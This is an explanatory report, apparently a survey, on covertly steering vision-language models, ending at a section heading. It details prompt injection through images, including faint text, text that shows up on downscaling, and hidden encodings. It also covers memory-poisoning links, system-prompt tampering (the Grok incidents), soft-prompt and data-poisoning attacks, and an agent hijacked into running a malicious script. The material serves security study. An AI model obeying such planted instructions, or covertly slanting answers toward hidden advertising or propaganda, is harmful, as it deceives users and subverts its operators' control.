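# Covert steering of vision-language models through prompts, soft prompts and fine-tuning

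## How a vision-language model forms an answer and where an attacker can interfere

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to identify landmarks, read charts or decide what to cook, and companies build them into shopping and dining apps. Covert steering means making a VLM's answers serve an attacker's aim while still fitting the question and the image. For example, a user who photographs a plate of sushi and asks where to eat might get sensible advice with an unauthorised advertisement at the end. Researchers have produced this effect by writing instructions for the model, computing inputs that push its answers in a chosen direction, and training it further on doctored examples. Each method acts on a different part of the process that produces an answer.

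### From photo and question to answer

Suppose someone sends a VLM the sushi photo with the question "Can you recommend somewhere to eat this?" The text takes a shorter path through the system than the photo. Software splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, each list has 4,096 numbers, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

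The photo needs more work. An image encoder, a neural network that extracts visual features, divides the picture into small squares called patches and computes a list of numbers for each. These lists have neither the length nor the meaning that the language model expects, so a much smaller component, the projection layer, converts each of them into a vector as long as a word's embedding. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced an open research model called LLaVA that does this with one matrix multiplication:

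H = W · Z

Here Z stands for the encoder's features, W for a matrix learned in training, and H for the resulting "visual tokens". LLaVA's encoder cuts every picture into 576 patches, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) explains. The language model therefore receives the sushi picture as 576 vectors, along with about ten for the question.

The language model receives the two sets of vectors as one sequence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, write this step as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

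y = Dec( Text(p) ⊕ Img(x) )

The text encoder processes the prompt p, and the image encoder and projection layer process the image x. The two results are joined end to end (written ⊕), in an order that varies between models, and the language model Dec generates the answer y from them one token at a time. At each position, Dec computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the prompt and the answer so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Many positions have several acceptable continuations, so a small shift in the probabilities there can change the general meaning of an answer without making it ungrammatical or off-topic.

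Newer models mostly keep this design and add to it. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projection layer that merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into a single token, and extra connections that add features from three levels of the image encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Qwen3.5 was trained on text, images and video together, and its visual tokens still go into the same stream as the words. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes an exception, in which only 12 of the language model's 48 layers receive image features, through a separate mechanism called cross-attention. The image can still influence every answer through those 12 layers, so the separation alone is no reason to think the model is safe.

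This pipeline is continuous from pixels to probabilities. An attacker with a copy of the weights (the numbers set by training) can therefore calculate how a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the probability of a chosen answer, and then change all the pixels accordingly. Text can't be adjusted this gradually, because changing a word means replacing it with a different one.

### System prompts, soft prompts and training

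Most applications put a system prompt before the user's question in the sequence. It contains standing instructions from the operator, such as to act as a cooking assistant and keep answers short. Users usually do not see it, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, notes that users may not know such messages exist. The *Model Spec* also ranks instructions by source. An application developer's instructions override a user's, and text inside an image has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some.

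This ranking is an aim of training. The system prompt, the question and the image all become vectors in one input, so the model must learn to treat an order from the operator differently from the same order on a photographed sign. OpenAI concedes in the same document that its production models do not yet fully follow the ranking.

Engineers call a written prompt a hard prompt, because its author has to choose from a fixed vocabulary. The model, however, only ever processes the embeddings, and nothing forces those to come from words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, exploited this. They gave the model extra vectors with adjustable values, kept its weights frozen, and used backpropagation, which calculates how each number contributes to the error, to adjust the vectors until the outputs matched a set of examples. The result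 is a soft prompt. It corresponds to no readable text, so nobody can inspect it by reading it. Their motive was economy: one frozen model can serve many tasks, with a small soft prompt for each. With H now standing for the learned vectors, the input to a VLM becomes:

[ H ; Img(x) ; Text(p) ]

Someone typing into a chat window cannot submit vectors, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an outsider cannot inject instructions directly with a soft prompt. But anyone can post an image, and the model converts its pixels into vectors in the same sequence as the text. Their attack alters an image until its visual tokens act as a soft prompt.

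The remaining influence on the answer is the model's weights. After its first training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Developers teach it to answer them by instruction tuning, which is further training on sample requests paired with good answers. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues first trained only the projection matrix, using 595,000 captioned images. They then trained the language model as well, using 158,000 sample instructions, and kept the image encoder frozen. They computed the training error only on the answer tokens. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had written the 158,000 samples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images.

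Instruction tuning gives an attacker two openings. It trains a model to follow written instructions, including an attacker's. It also cannot distinguish good sample answers from corrupt ones, so if the answers about food all end with a slogan, it trains the model to produce the slogan along with the rest of the answer. *Hidden Ads* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026), an advertising attack on VLMs, uses the standard training objective for its poisoned data and needs no special technique.

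One further feature of these systems extends the reach of a manipulated image. A VLM keeps no memory of its own between one request and the next, so something has to supply the earlier conversation each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, tells them to send the full history with every request by default. The history includes the pictures. Anthropic's *Vision* guide states that Claude has access to every image from earlier turns, and counts a photo of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels as 1,296 visual tokens. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, write the probability of the answer at turn i as:

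P( yᵢ | cᵢ ⊕ tᵢ , x )

The new question is tᵢ, and cᵢ holds all earlier questions and answers. The image x appears in the expression at every turn, so if our user moves from sushi to flights and then to cars, the model still has the sushi photo in its input when it gives advice on cars. When a conversation grows too long to fit, ChatGPT drops part of the history, which may include an old picture. It prioritizes keeping the newest and most relevant content.

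### What counts as covert steering

Zhang and colleagues define success by two tests, each with the value 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The first, α(y, z), is 1 when the answer y has the property z that the attacker wants, such as a positive tone, a party-political slant or a link to a certain website. The second, β(p, x, y), is 1 when y is an appropriate response to question p about image x. The attacker needs both:

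α(y, z) = β(p, x, y) = 1

A reply to the sushi question passes only the first test if it is just a slogan, and only the second if it gives good restaurant advice without the slogan.

A reply can pass the second test without being true. Schlarmann and Hein, for example, planted a recommendation to buy the "Apple iCar", a car that does not exist. It is a fluent, relevant reply to "Which one do you recommend?", and a hurried user might accept it, though a strict judge would fail it. Zhang and colleagues use separate evaluator models to judge replies, so their success rates depend partly on what those models accept as appropriate.

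Their altered images steer every answer about the picture. Other attacks wait for a trigger, and for these a third condition applies: on all other inputs the model has to behave normally. Yao and colleagues state it as a rule with two cases. Let r be the answer the model would ordinarily give, S the slogan, and g a switch that equals 1 only if the input concerns the chosen subject, say food, and the user is also asking for a recommendation:

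answer = r followed by S, if g = 1
answer = r, if g = 0

The switch stays at 0 for a photo of sushi with the question "What fish is this?" and for a request to recommend a novel. An operator who checks the model with a hundred ordinary questions may never see the slogan, which is the main reason a conditional attack is hard to find. Schlarmann and Hein apply the same condition over the course of a conversation, counting an attempt as successful only if the planted message appears when the user raises the trigger topic and not in any earlier turn.

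Two better-known kinds of attack lack the second condition. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its safety rules, for example by producing toxic text. The output can ignore the image because only the attacker reads it. In an ordinary adversarial example, someone alters an image so that the model makes an error, such as describing a dog as a truck. The victim can discover the error by looking at the image. In covert steering, an unsuspecting reader can see the image, so the answer has to hold up when the reader compares the two.

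The idea predates the current generation of VLMs. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained text-only models to summarise news accurately but to make the summary positive whenever an article mentioned a chosen name. They called this technique model spinning. Earlier backdoors, meaning planted behaviours that appear only under a certain condition, had made models produce wrong outputs. But many tasks have several acceptable outputs, and a spun model favours the one that suits the attacker. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noted that a model cannot be both correct and spun on a task with a single correct answer. By that reasoning, an attacker could slant the answer to "Should I buy this stock?" but could not slant a count of the dogs in a photo without making it wrong. Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, describe their altered images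 as the equivalent of model spinning for unmodified models.

### Who can interfere, and at which point

Each part of the input, and the weights that process it, can have a different supplier.

| Attacker | What the attacker must control | What the attacker does not control | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of an application | The system prompt | The weights; users' questions and images | The application's users |
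| Stranger who posts an image | The pixels of that image | The question, the system prompt, the weights | Anyone who gives the image to a VLM |
| Supplier of a soft prompt | The vectors placed before the input | The weights; users' questions and images | The operator who installs it, and the users |
| Supplier of training data or weights | Some of the training examples, or the finished model | The system prompt and inputs in later use | Developers who build on the model, and their users |

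An operator can steer a model without breaking into anything, because the operator writes the system prompt. Platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store and Amazon Bedrock let developers add their own instructions to a commercial model. Steering counts as an attack only if the operator conceals it, so openly labeled advertisements do not qualify. The model is poorly placed to refuse such instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that users' goals may not align with the developer's, and that in applications built on its API the model cannot know whether there is a user distinct from the developer.

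A stranger who supplies an image has the least control of anyone in the table but the largest pool of possible victims. Schlarmann and Hein imagine an attractive picture on social media or a stock-photo site that people download and show to their assistants. The stranger does not know what they will ask. To compute how to alter the image, the stranger also usually needs white-box access to some model, meaning the ability to read its weights. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and gray-box access, where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as knowing only the image encoder. Commercial models mostly offer black-box access, so an image built on an open model has to transfer, meaning it must work on a model it was not optimised for.

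To use a soft prompt, an attacker needs either a service that accepts embeddings from outside or a compromised server, both of which are unusual. Yao and colleagues cite the prompt-tuning service of Google's Vertex AI as an example of such a service. This route seems to offer attackers the fewest opportunities of the four, since an ordinary application gives third parties no way to insert vectors.

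Attackers who supply weights can publish a doctored model on a sharing site such as Hugging Face and wait for developers to adopt it. They have the deepest access to the system, but they can't observe it once others are using it. They also can't choose the system prompt that a later developer writes, so the planted behaviour has to work under any system prompt. Someone who contributes only training data has even less control, because another party picks the model, mixes in other data and runs the training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered such supply-chain attacks realistic because training is expensive, which leads developers to rely on other people's code, data and models.

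### Measuring an attack

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. It doesn't show whether a conditional attack is limited to triggered inputs, since a model that advertised in every answer would score 100%. Yao and colleagues therefore report injection recall, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's message, and injection precision, the share of inserted messages that appear in answers to triggered inputs. They combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. A related measure, the false-positive rate, is the share of untriggered inputs that receive the message.

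Take 1,000 queries to a doctored model, of which 250 are requests for recommendations about food and so meet the trigger. Suppose the model adds the slogan to 240 of these and also, by mistake, to 15 of the other 750. Recall is 240 ÷ 250, or 96%, and the false-positive rate is 15 ÷ 750, or 2%. The slogan has appeared 255 times in all, so precision is 240 ÷ 255, about 94%. Now put the same model in a general-purpose assistant, where only 50 queries in 1,000 meet the trigger:

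| | 250 triggered queries | 50 triggered queries |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered, slogan added | 240 | 48 |
| Triggered, no slogan | 10 | 2 |
| Not triggered, slogan added | 15 | 19 |
| Not triggered, no slogan | 735 | 931 |
| Recall | 96% | 96% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 94% | 72% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Nothing about the model has changed. With recall R, false-positive rate F and a triggered share s, precision is:

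R·s ÷ ( R·s + F·(1 − s) )

As s shrinks, stray messages come to outnumber intended ones. When one query in a hundred is triggered, precision in this example falls to 33%. In the training sets of Yao and colleagues, between 12% and 28% of the examples met the trigger, depending on the subject. A shopping app might see shares like that, but a general assistant would probably see far lower ones, so precision measured on a test set with many triggers would overstate how precise the attack is in a general assistant. The false-positive rate carries over better from one setting to another. It also better reflects the risk of discovery. At a rate of 2%, a tester who asks only unrelated questions sees the slogan in about one answer in fifty.

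Under Schlarmann and Hein's stricter count, a single stray message makes the whole conversation a failure, so an attack is less likely to succeed in longer conversations. If each unrelated turn had an independent 2% chance of a leak, only about 60% of conversations would get through 25 such turns without one. Studies also differ in what they count as the message. Yao and colleagues count an injection only if the answer ends with the exact slogan, so a paraphrase is scored as a failure, while Schlarmann and Hein search for keywords. Success rates from different experiments are therefore not directly comparable, even when they have the same name.

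Clean accuracy is how well an attacked model performs its normal task on inputs without the trigger. A marked drop would harm the attacker, since users abandon a poor assistant and operators investigate it. The measured drop depends on the baseline, because fine-tuning changes a model's accuracy even when the data are clean. Yao and colleagues therefore compare their doctored weights with the same model trained on clean data. Their accuracy figure also covers questions with the trigger, which the model has to answer correctly while also advertising.

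## Written instructions in system prompts and in images

The easiest way to steer a VLM is to put written instructions where the model will process them. An operator can do this in the system prompt. An outsider can also place instructions in the model's input to make it follow them instead of its user or operator, which security researchers call prompt injection. Neither method needs access to the weights, though the strongest recent injections take much trial and error.

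### Why models follow planted instructions

Ordinary software can separate commands from data. If a programmer marks a customer's name as data, the database stores it without executing it, even if the name is a valid command. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Render Before Reading* that a language model has no fixed grammar to enforce such a mark. A label declaring a passage untrusted is just more tokens in the same sequence, and attackers can also write labels.

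Training then makes the model more likely to comply. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues compared how often four open models followed planted instructions before and after instruction tuning. The rate rose from 2.4% to 69.0% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and from 14.3% to 90.5% for the smallest version of InternVL3.5. For the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 it rose only from 50.0% to 57.1%, so much of that model's tendency to comply came from something other than instruction tuning.

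A model can read an instruction without acting on it. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) wrote text across a photo of a tiger telling the model to ignore the picture and just say hello, then asked what the photo showed. Every model could report the words when asked about them, but those with up to 32 billion parameters still described the tiger. A 72-billion-parameter LLaVA, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max and OpenAI's GPT-4 models followed the instruction. Only the GPT-4 models followed a harder instruction to answer as if the tiger were a cat.

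Zhu's conclusion that obedience grows with size may have been fair for those models, but it does not describe the strongest models of 2026. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues put seven standard injections into text documents and recorded success rates of 98.2% on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5.4% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and zero on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All three can follow instructions well, but they evidently differ in how well they were trained to ignore instructions from the wrong source.

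### Changes to the system prompt and to memory

An instruction in the system prompt carries the operator's priority, so it doesn't have to overcome any such training. Anyone who can edit the prompt, including a rogue employee or an intruder, gets the same advantage.

The best-documented case concerns Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. The replies stopped after a few hours. xAI then announced that "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

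Whoever edited Grok's prompt had circumvented xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It was the second such incident, as xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February after Grok briefly censored certain sources. The company did not name the person responsible. None of the accounts mentions an image, and changing the prompt would not have required one.

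People noticed the change because the replies were so obviously out of place. They passed one of the two tests for covert steering, since they had the property the editor wanted, but failed the other because they were not appropriate answers. Grok told users that its prompt required the message even when the query was unrelated. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, a report on DeepLearning.AI's website, warns that a chatbot is not a reliable source on such matters. But if Grok's account was right, the instruction lacked a condition limiting it to relevant questions. Had it applied only to questions about South Africa, the answers would have been on topic, and readers might have taken them for the model's ordinary view. Yao and colleagues include such a condition in their advertising attack. The Grok case therefore shows how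 people catch a clumsy change, but very little about how many careful ones have escaped notice.

xAI promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock and a stricter review process. It also began to publish its prompts, and xAI now has a public repository for those of the Grok assistant and the bot on X. The next scandal exposed a weakness in this remedy. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments, which CBS News reported along with Musk's explanation that the bot had been too compliant with users. xAI later blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relates. The company's account quoted a sentence from the prompt that told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison looked for that sentence in the history of the published prompts and did not find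 it. xAI was updating the repository by hand. Publication helps outside checkers only if the published prompt is the one in use.

Outsiders can also add to an assistant's standing instructions through its memory. Many assistants save facts and preferences about a user and apply them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies exploiting this with website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Each button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The model receives the whole message as the user's words, so a rule that ranks users above web pages gives no protection.

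Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts put whole paragraphs of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Free tools generate the links, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

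The evidence in this case came from the links, not from anybody noticing strange answers. The instructions were in web addresses, and no images were involved. Dozens of companies tried to plant recommendations, but the figures count only attempts, and we do not know how many people received biased advice as a result. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

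### Lettering that anyone can see

An attacker who can't edit a model's prompt or memory can still write instructions in an image. If the lettering is plain, people can read it too, so the attacker has to hope that nobody looks closely. That is plausible when software passes documents to the model automatically, but less so when someone uploads a personal photo.

Apart from the problem of visibility, words planted in an image normally have to compete with a user's request. Some earlier experiments avoided this competition. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison with an older lettering attack, and keeps that attack's original user request to describe "the content and text in the image". The paper notes that without this request, the model might have no particular reason to read the planted words.

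*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested written instructions in images under realistic conditions. It paired each of 100 scanned documents with an ordinary question about its contents and gave the model access to a software tool. The attacker controlled only the image and wanted the model to issue an exact command to the tool, such as one to pay a bill. A command with even one wrong argument counted as a failure. Text in the image that simply described what the attacker wanted, as in earlier research, succeeded in at most 18% of cases on the three commercial models.

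In their own attack, the attacker writes the exact text they want in the image and asks the model to begin its reply with it. The model can do this and still answer the user's question. The researchers then added an automated search. One model writes 32 variants of the request, software places each at the top of the document and submits it to the target, and a judge model scores the replies from 1 to 10. The best variant becomes the starting point for the next round. The search stops at the first success or after 50 rounds, so it takes up to 1,600 queries per image. The researchers also started new searches from a library of wordings that had worked before.

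| Model | Attacker's wish described | Exact text supplied | Exact text, library and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 85% |

Supplying the exact text was enough to break some of the open models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 mostly resisted until the search had run for a while, and successful searches on Claude took a median of 17 rounds. Testing each model once would have made both look nearly safe.

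Chen and colleagues also asked for personal data contained in a system prompt that instructed the model not to reveal it. They succeeded in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

These rates assume an attacker who can test the text on the real question and document, which someone who posts a picture for strangers to find cannot do. When the researchers moved the finished text to a different document with a different question, success fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini. Text developed against Claude worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. Position also mattered. When the same line appeared in the middle of the page instead of at the top, it never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 18% of cases on Claude.

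Chen and colleagues consider it much easier for an image to push a reply in a general direction than to make the model produce an exact command, such as one to pay a bill. If they are right, an advertiser who wants only a favourable mention of any kind might do better than the table suggests, but they did not test this.

### Lettering too faint to notice

An attacker can make written instructions in an image harder to notice by colouring the words nearly the same as their background. A person then sees an ordinary photo, while the image encoder still receives small differences in pixel values that form letters.

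Zhu's algorithm for this searches the picture for the areas of most uniform colour, such as a wall or the sky, and shifts the pixels under each letter by a fixed amount. That amount is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change to a pixel that the attacker allows. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 changes each colour value by about 3% of the full range. The test set was 500 photos of cats and dogs. The 72-billion-parameter LLaVA had to choose the right breed from four options, while the faint text was an instruction to name a particular wrong one. Without an attack, it was right 91.0% of the time. The table gives the share of photos for which it named the breed the attacker had chosen.

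| Budget ε | Text written once | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 26.6% | 35.2% | 37.6% |
| 16/255 | 48.6% | 65.4% | 64.2% |
| 32/255 | 69.4% | 76.6% | 76.4% |

By chance, the figure would be about 3%, a third of the model's ordinary error rate, so even the faintest text had a large effect. Repeating the text helped up to a point, and Zhu suspects that too many copies interfere with one another. Zhu found the text at 8/255 very hard to notice but did not test whether other people would see it. The attack also produces an error that anyone who knows the breed would catch. It tests how well a model follows faint text, but to steer a model covertly, an attacker would have to ask for something harder to check.

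Other experiments also show that models can read text that people tend to miss. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) describes three ways to disguise text: 25% opacity, near-black on black, and near-white on white. Most models still detected the words, especially the near-black and near-white ones. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) compares ways of colouring the letters to match the picture. One of the simplest worked best. It gave the whole message a single colour, derived from the average colour of the area behind it. Chen and colleagues object that this last attack did not have to compete with a user's request.

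That objection matters, because when Chen and colleagues gradually reduced the contrast of their own line of text until it almost matched the page, its success rate on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 dropped from 47% to zero. On Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell only from 85% to 77%. At least on the two more resistant models, text faint enough that a person might overlook it doesn't work.

### Text that appears only when the image shrinks

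Software often resizes a picture before a model processes it, so the model may receive a different image from the one the user sees. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine texture but leaves broad patches of light and dark. An attacker can arrange those patches into letters.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, trained an image generator to do this. It receives a black-and-white map of the message and a description of a busy scene, such as woven cloth, dense leaves or reptile scales, and paints the scene so that its shading follows the letters. An open model, Qwen2.5-VL, then looks at each result at 512 × 512 pixels and again at 64 × 64. The researchers kept only the images whose message it found in the small version and missed in the large one, and they trained the generator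 further on those. With b equal to 1 if a model reports the message at a given size and 0 if not, the condition is:

success = (1 − b₅₁₂) · b₆₄

They applied the same condition to 300 new images and four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average success rate was 58.75%, and the best existing generator they compared it with reached 41.08%. But the effect depends on extreme shrinking:

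| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues describe shrinking images to thumbnails 64 pixels wide as a stress test, and do not assume that working systems shrink them so far. An app that sent such thumbnails to its model to save money could be exposed, while one that sent reasonably sharp photos would be at little risk from this particular method.

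The experiment also measures whether models can read the hidden text, not whether they obey it, because the researchers asked each model outright what text it could see. In a second test, they placed the images on web pages that AI agents had to navigate. Gemini 3 Flash detected the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.00%, against 2.33% in the baseline condition. If this test used the same 300 cases, the difference is five cases. The attack counts as successful only if the model misses the message at full size. The researchers don't claim that people miss it, so the message may be more visible to people than the attack's name implies.

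### Messages encoded in pixel values

Steganography, which hides messages inside other data, disguises them more thoroughly. The simplest technique stores a message in the last binary digit of each pixel value. Changing that digit alters the pixel too little for the eye to detect, and the picture contains no letters of any size.

Pathade (2025), in *Invisible Injections*, hid 200 prompts in images using this method and two others. One alters the frequency components that JPEG compression uses, and the other trains a neural network to choose where to hide the message. Across eight models, most of them now old, a combination of the three methods influenced the output in 24.3% of attempts. On the commercial models (GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro Vision), the rate was between 14.8% and 18.3%. In a test, 150 people told altered pictures from originals 54.2% of the time. Pathade calls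 this indistinguishable from guessing, but the reported confidence interval, 51.4% to 57.0%, lies just above 50%.

The method is fragile. Prompts of 5 to 10 tokens worked in 31.2% of attempts, but prompts of 26 to 30 tokens worked in only 9.4%. Only 38.9% of the attacks still worked after a simulation of Instagram's image processing.

There is also reason to doubt the main result, because software that extracts a steganographic message has to know where the bits are. Pathade scatters them over the picture in an order that depends on a secret key, which the VLM doesn't have. The paper suggests that altered patches influence the model's attention, but this would not put the bits back in order. It is also odd that plain visible text scored only 8.2% in the same study, a third of the rate for hidden messages. Zhu and Chen and colleagues both obtained far higher rates with visible text. Until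 someone replicates the finding on current models, hidden encoding is the least well supported of the image attacks described here.

### When the text and the image disagree

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested which instruction vision-language models follow when a written instruction contradicts one in an image. They wrote 21 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as replying "HELLO" or "GOODBYE", writing about a cat or a dog, and answering in French or German. They gave the models one instruction from each pair as text and the other as an image of text, with identical framing and no system prompt. The researchers also swapped which instruction was in the image and which came first, and ran every combination five times, for a total of 420 queries to each of six models.

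The models followed a single instruction almost every time, whether it came as text or as an image. When given an instruction in each form, all six models followed the text more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the image, and Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, about 300 times as often. The second ratio is imprecise because, with 420 queries, it implies that Kimi-K2.6 followed the image in roughly one case, and one more such case would have halved the ratio.

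The researchers trace this to instruction tuning, in which orders nearly always arrive as text, while images are something to describe or answer questions about. Their comparison of models before and after tuning supports this explanation. After tuning, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 followed planted text far more often, but it followed the same instructions in an image only 4.8 percentage points more often. The researchers also fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions presented as images. Injections through images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training data contained no attacks. Further training can therefore weaken the preference for text, and developers who teach models to operate computers from screenshots may do so unintentionally. For now, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues propose using the preference as a defense by converting untrusted text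 into images.

This result is compatible with the success of *Repeat-After-Me*, where models followed the image's instruction in up to 100% of cases. The conflict test used pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, whereas a model can start with the attacker's text and still answer the user. Earlier attacks that used lettering to describe a rival task mostly failed on the commercial models, which is consistent with the conflict test. Covert steering avoids such a conflict, which favours the attacker, since a recommendation at the end of a helpful answer contradicts nothing that the user asked for.

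The two studies also measure different things. A ratio between text and image shows which channel an attacker should choose if both are available, but someone who can only post a photo needs to know how often the photo works. The conflict test used each instruction unchanged, whereas the search in *Repeat-After-Me* could fail more than a thousand times on an image and still count as a success.

Attackers who combine text and images may gain more than from either alone. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, connected to a public chat channel. Its system prompt forbade it to follow instructions from outside data, and every message from a stranger arrived wrapped in warnings. Even after a long automated search, written injections failed every time on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then combined an image optimised by their search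 with a simple written message that made what followed look as if it came from the bot's owner. Success rose to 90% on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini. The text seems to have supplied the authority that an image lacks.

In these tests, the attacker's command overwrote one of the files that OpenClaw loads into its system prompt at every launch. One message and one image were enough to make a real agent download and run a malicious script. The researchers used the file to grant permission for dangerous actions, but an advertiser could use the same method to insert a standing recommendation, which would stay in the system prompt after the attacker deleted the image, until someone checked the file.

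## Soft prompts learned in the embedding space

An attacker who can put vectors into a model's input can steer it with a soft prompt, the sequence of learned embeddings described earlier, instead of searching for words that have the same effect. The soft prompt can make the model follow a rule that nobody has written down. Researchers have built such attacks on several kinds of model, but getting the vectors into someone else's assistant is harder than training them.

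### How prompt tuning works

Lester and colleagues called their method prompt tuning. Each training example pairs an input x with the answer y that the model should give. The learned vectors, H, start out as random numbers or as copies of real words' embeddings. The software then measures how improbable the model finds each desired answer, given H and the input:

L(H) = − Σₜ log p( yₜ | H, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

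The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and the software averages the result over the examples. Suppose the desired answer to the sushi question ends with a slogan, and the model at first gives the slogan's opening word a probability of 0.001. With natural logarithms, that word adds 6.9 to the loss. Once its probability reaches 0.9, it adds only 0.1. Backpropagation finds the gradient ∇L(H), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the software moves the vectors a small step η the other way:

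H ← H − η · ∇L(H)

Lester and colleagues took 30,000 such steps, with 32 examples in each.

The experiments used T5, a family of text-only Google models. On a standard set of language tasks, prompt tuning did worse than fine-tuning all the weights in the smaller models, but about equally well in the largest, which has 11 billion parameters. The largest model also performed well with a single learned vector. Most of the smaller ones needed more, though using more than 20 helped little.

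The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 uses embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of 32 vectors contains 131,072 trained numbers. Full fine-tuning can change all 9 billion parameters, nearly 70,000 times as many. The largest T5 has embeddings of the same length. A complete copy of it takes up 42 gigabytes, while 32 vectors stored at the same precision would take up about half a megabyte.

The compute needed for training doesn't fall by the same factor, because each step still involves a calculation through the whole model. That calculation requires the model's weights, so an attacker can use this method to train a soft prompt for an open model but not for a closed one. The attacker also can't expect to reuse the vectors in another model, where embeddings may have a different length and the numbers will have different meanings.

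### Why the method suits an attacker

Like instruction tuning, prompt tuning reproduces whatever its examples contain. If an attacker adds a slogan only to the example answers about food recommendations, training favours vectors that add it there and nowhere else. The same vectors precede every input, but the model processes them together with the question and the image, so their effect can vary with both.

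Yao and colleagues trained 32 vectors in this way on three generative VLMs and reached an F1 score of up to 0.95 for their advertisement. They kept their best written attack prompt in the input during training. Because that prompt stated the rule in readable text, the experiment doesn't show that the vectors could have encoded the rule on their own.

To find out whether people could interpret a soft prompt, Lester and colleagues looked up the words whose embeddings were closest to each learned vector. The neighbours of a single vector were often closely related, such as "technology" and "technological", or "entirely" and "completely". But the words nearest to successive vectors made little sense when read in sequence. Vectors trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which concerned nature or science, were often close to words such as "science" and "engineering".

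An inspector might therefore guess the subject of a soft prompt without learning what it does. In a soft prompt for a cooking assistant, vectors near "food" would look normal.

### One poisoned vector in a language model

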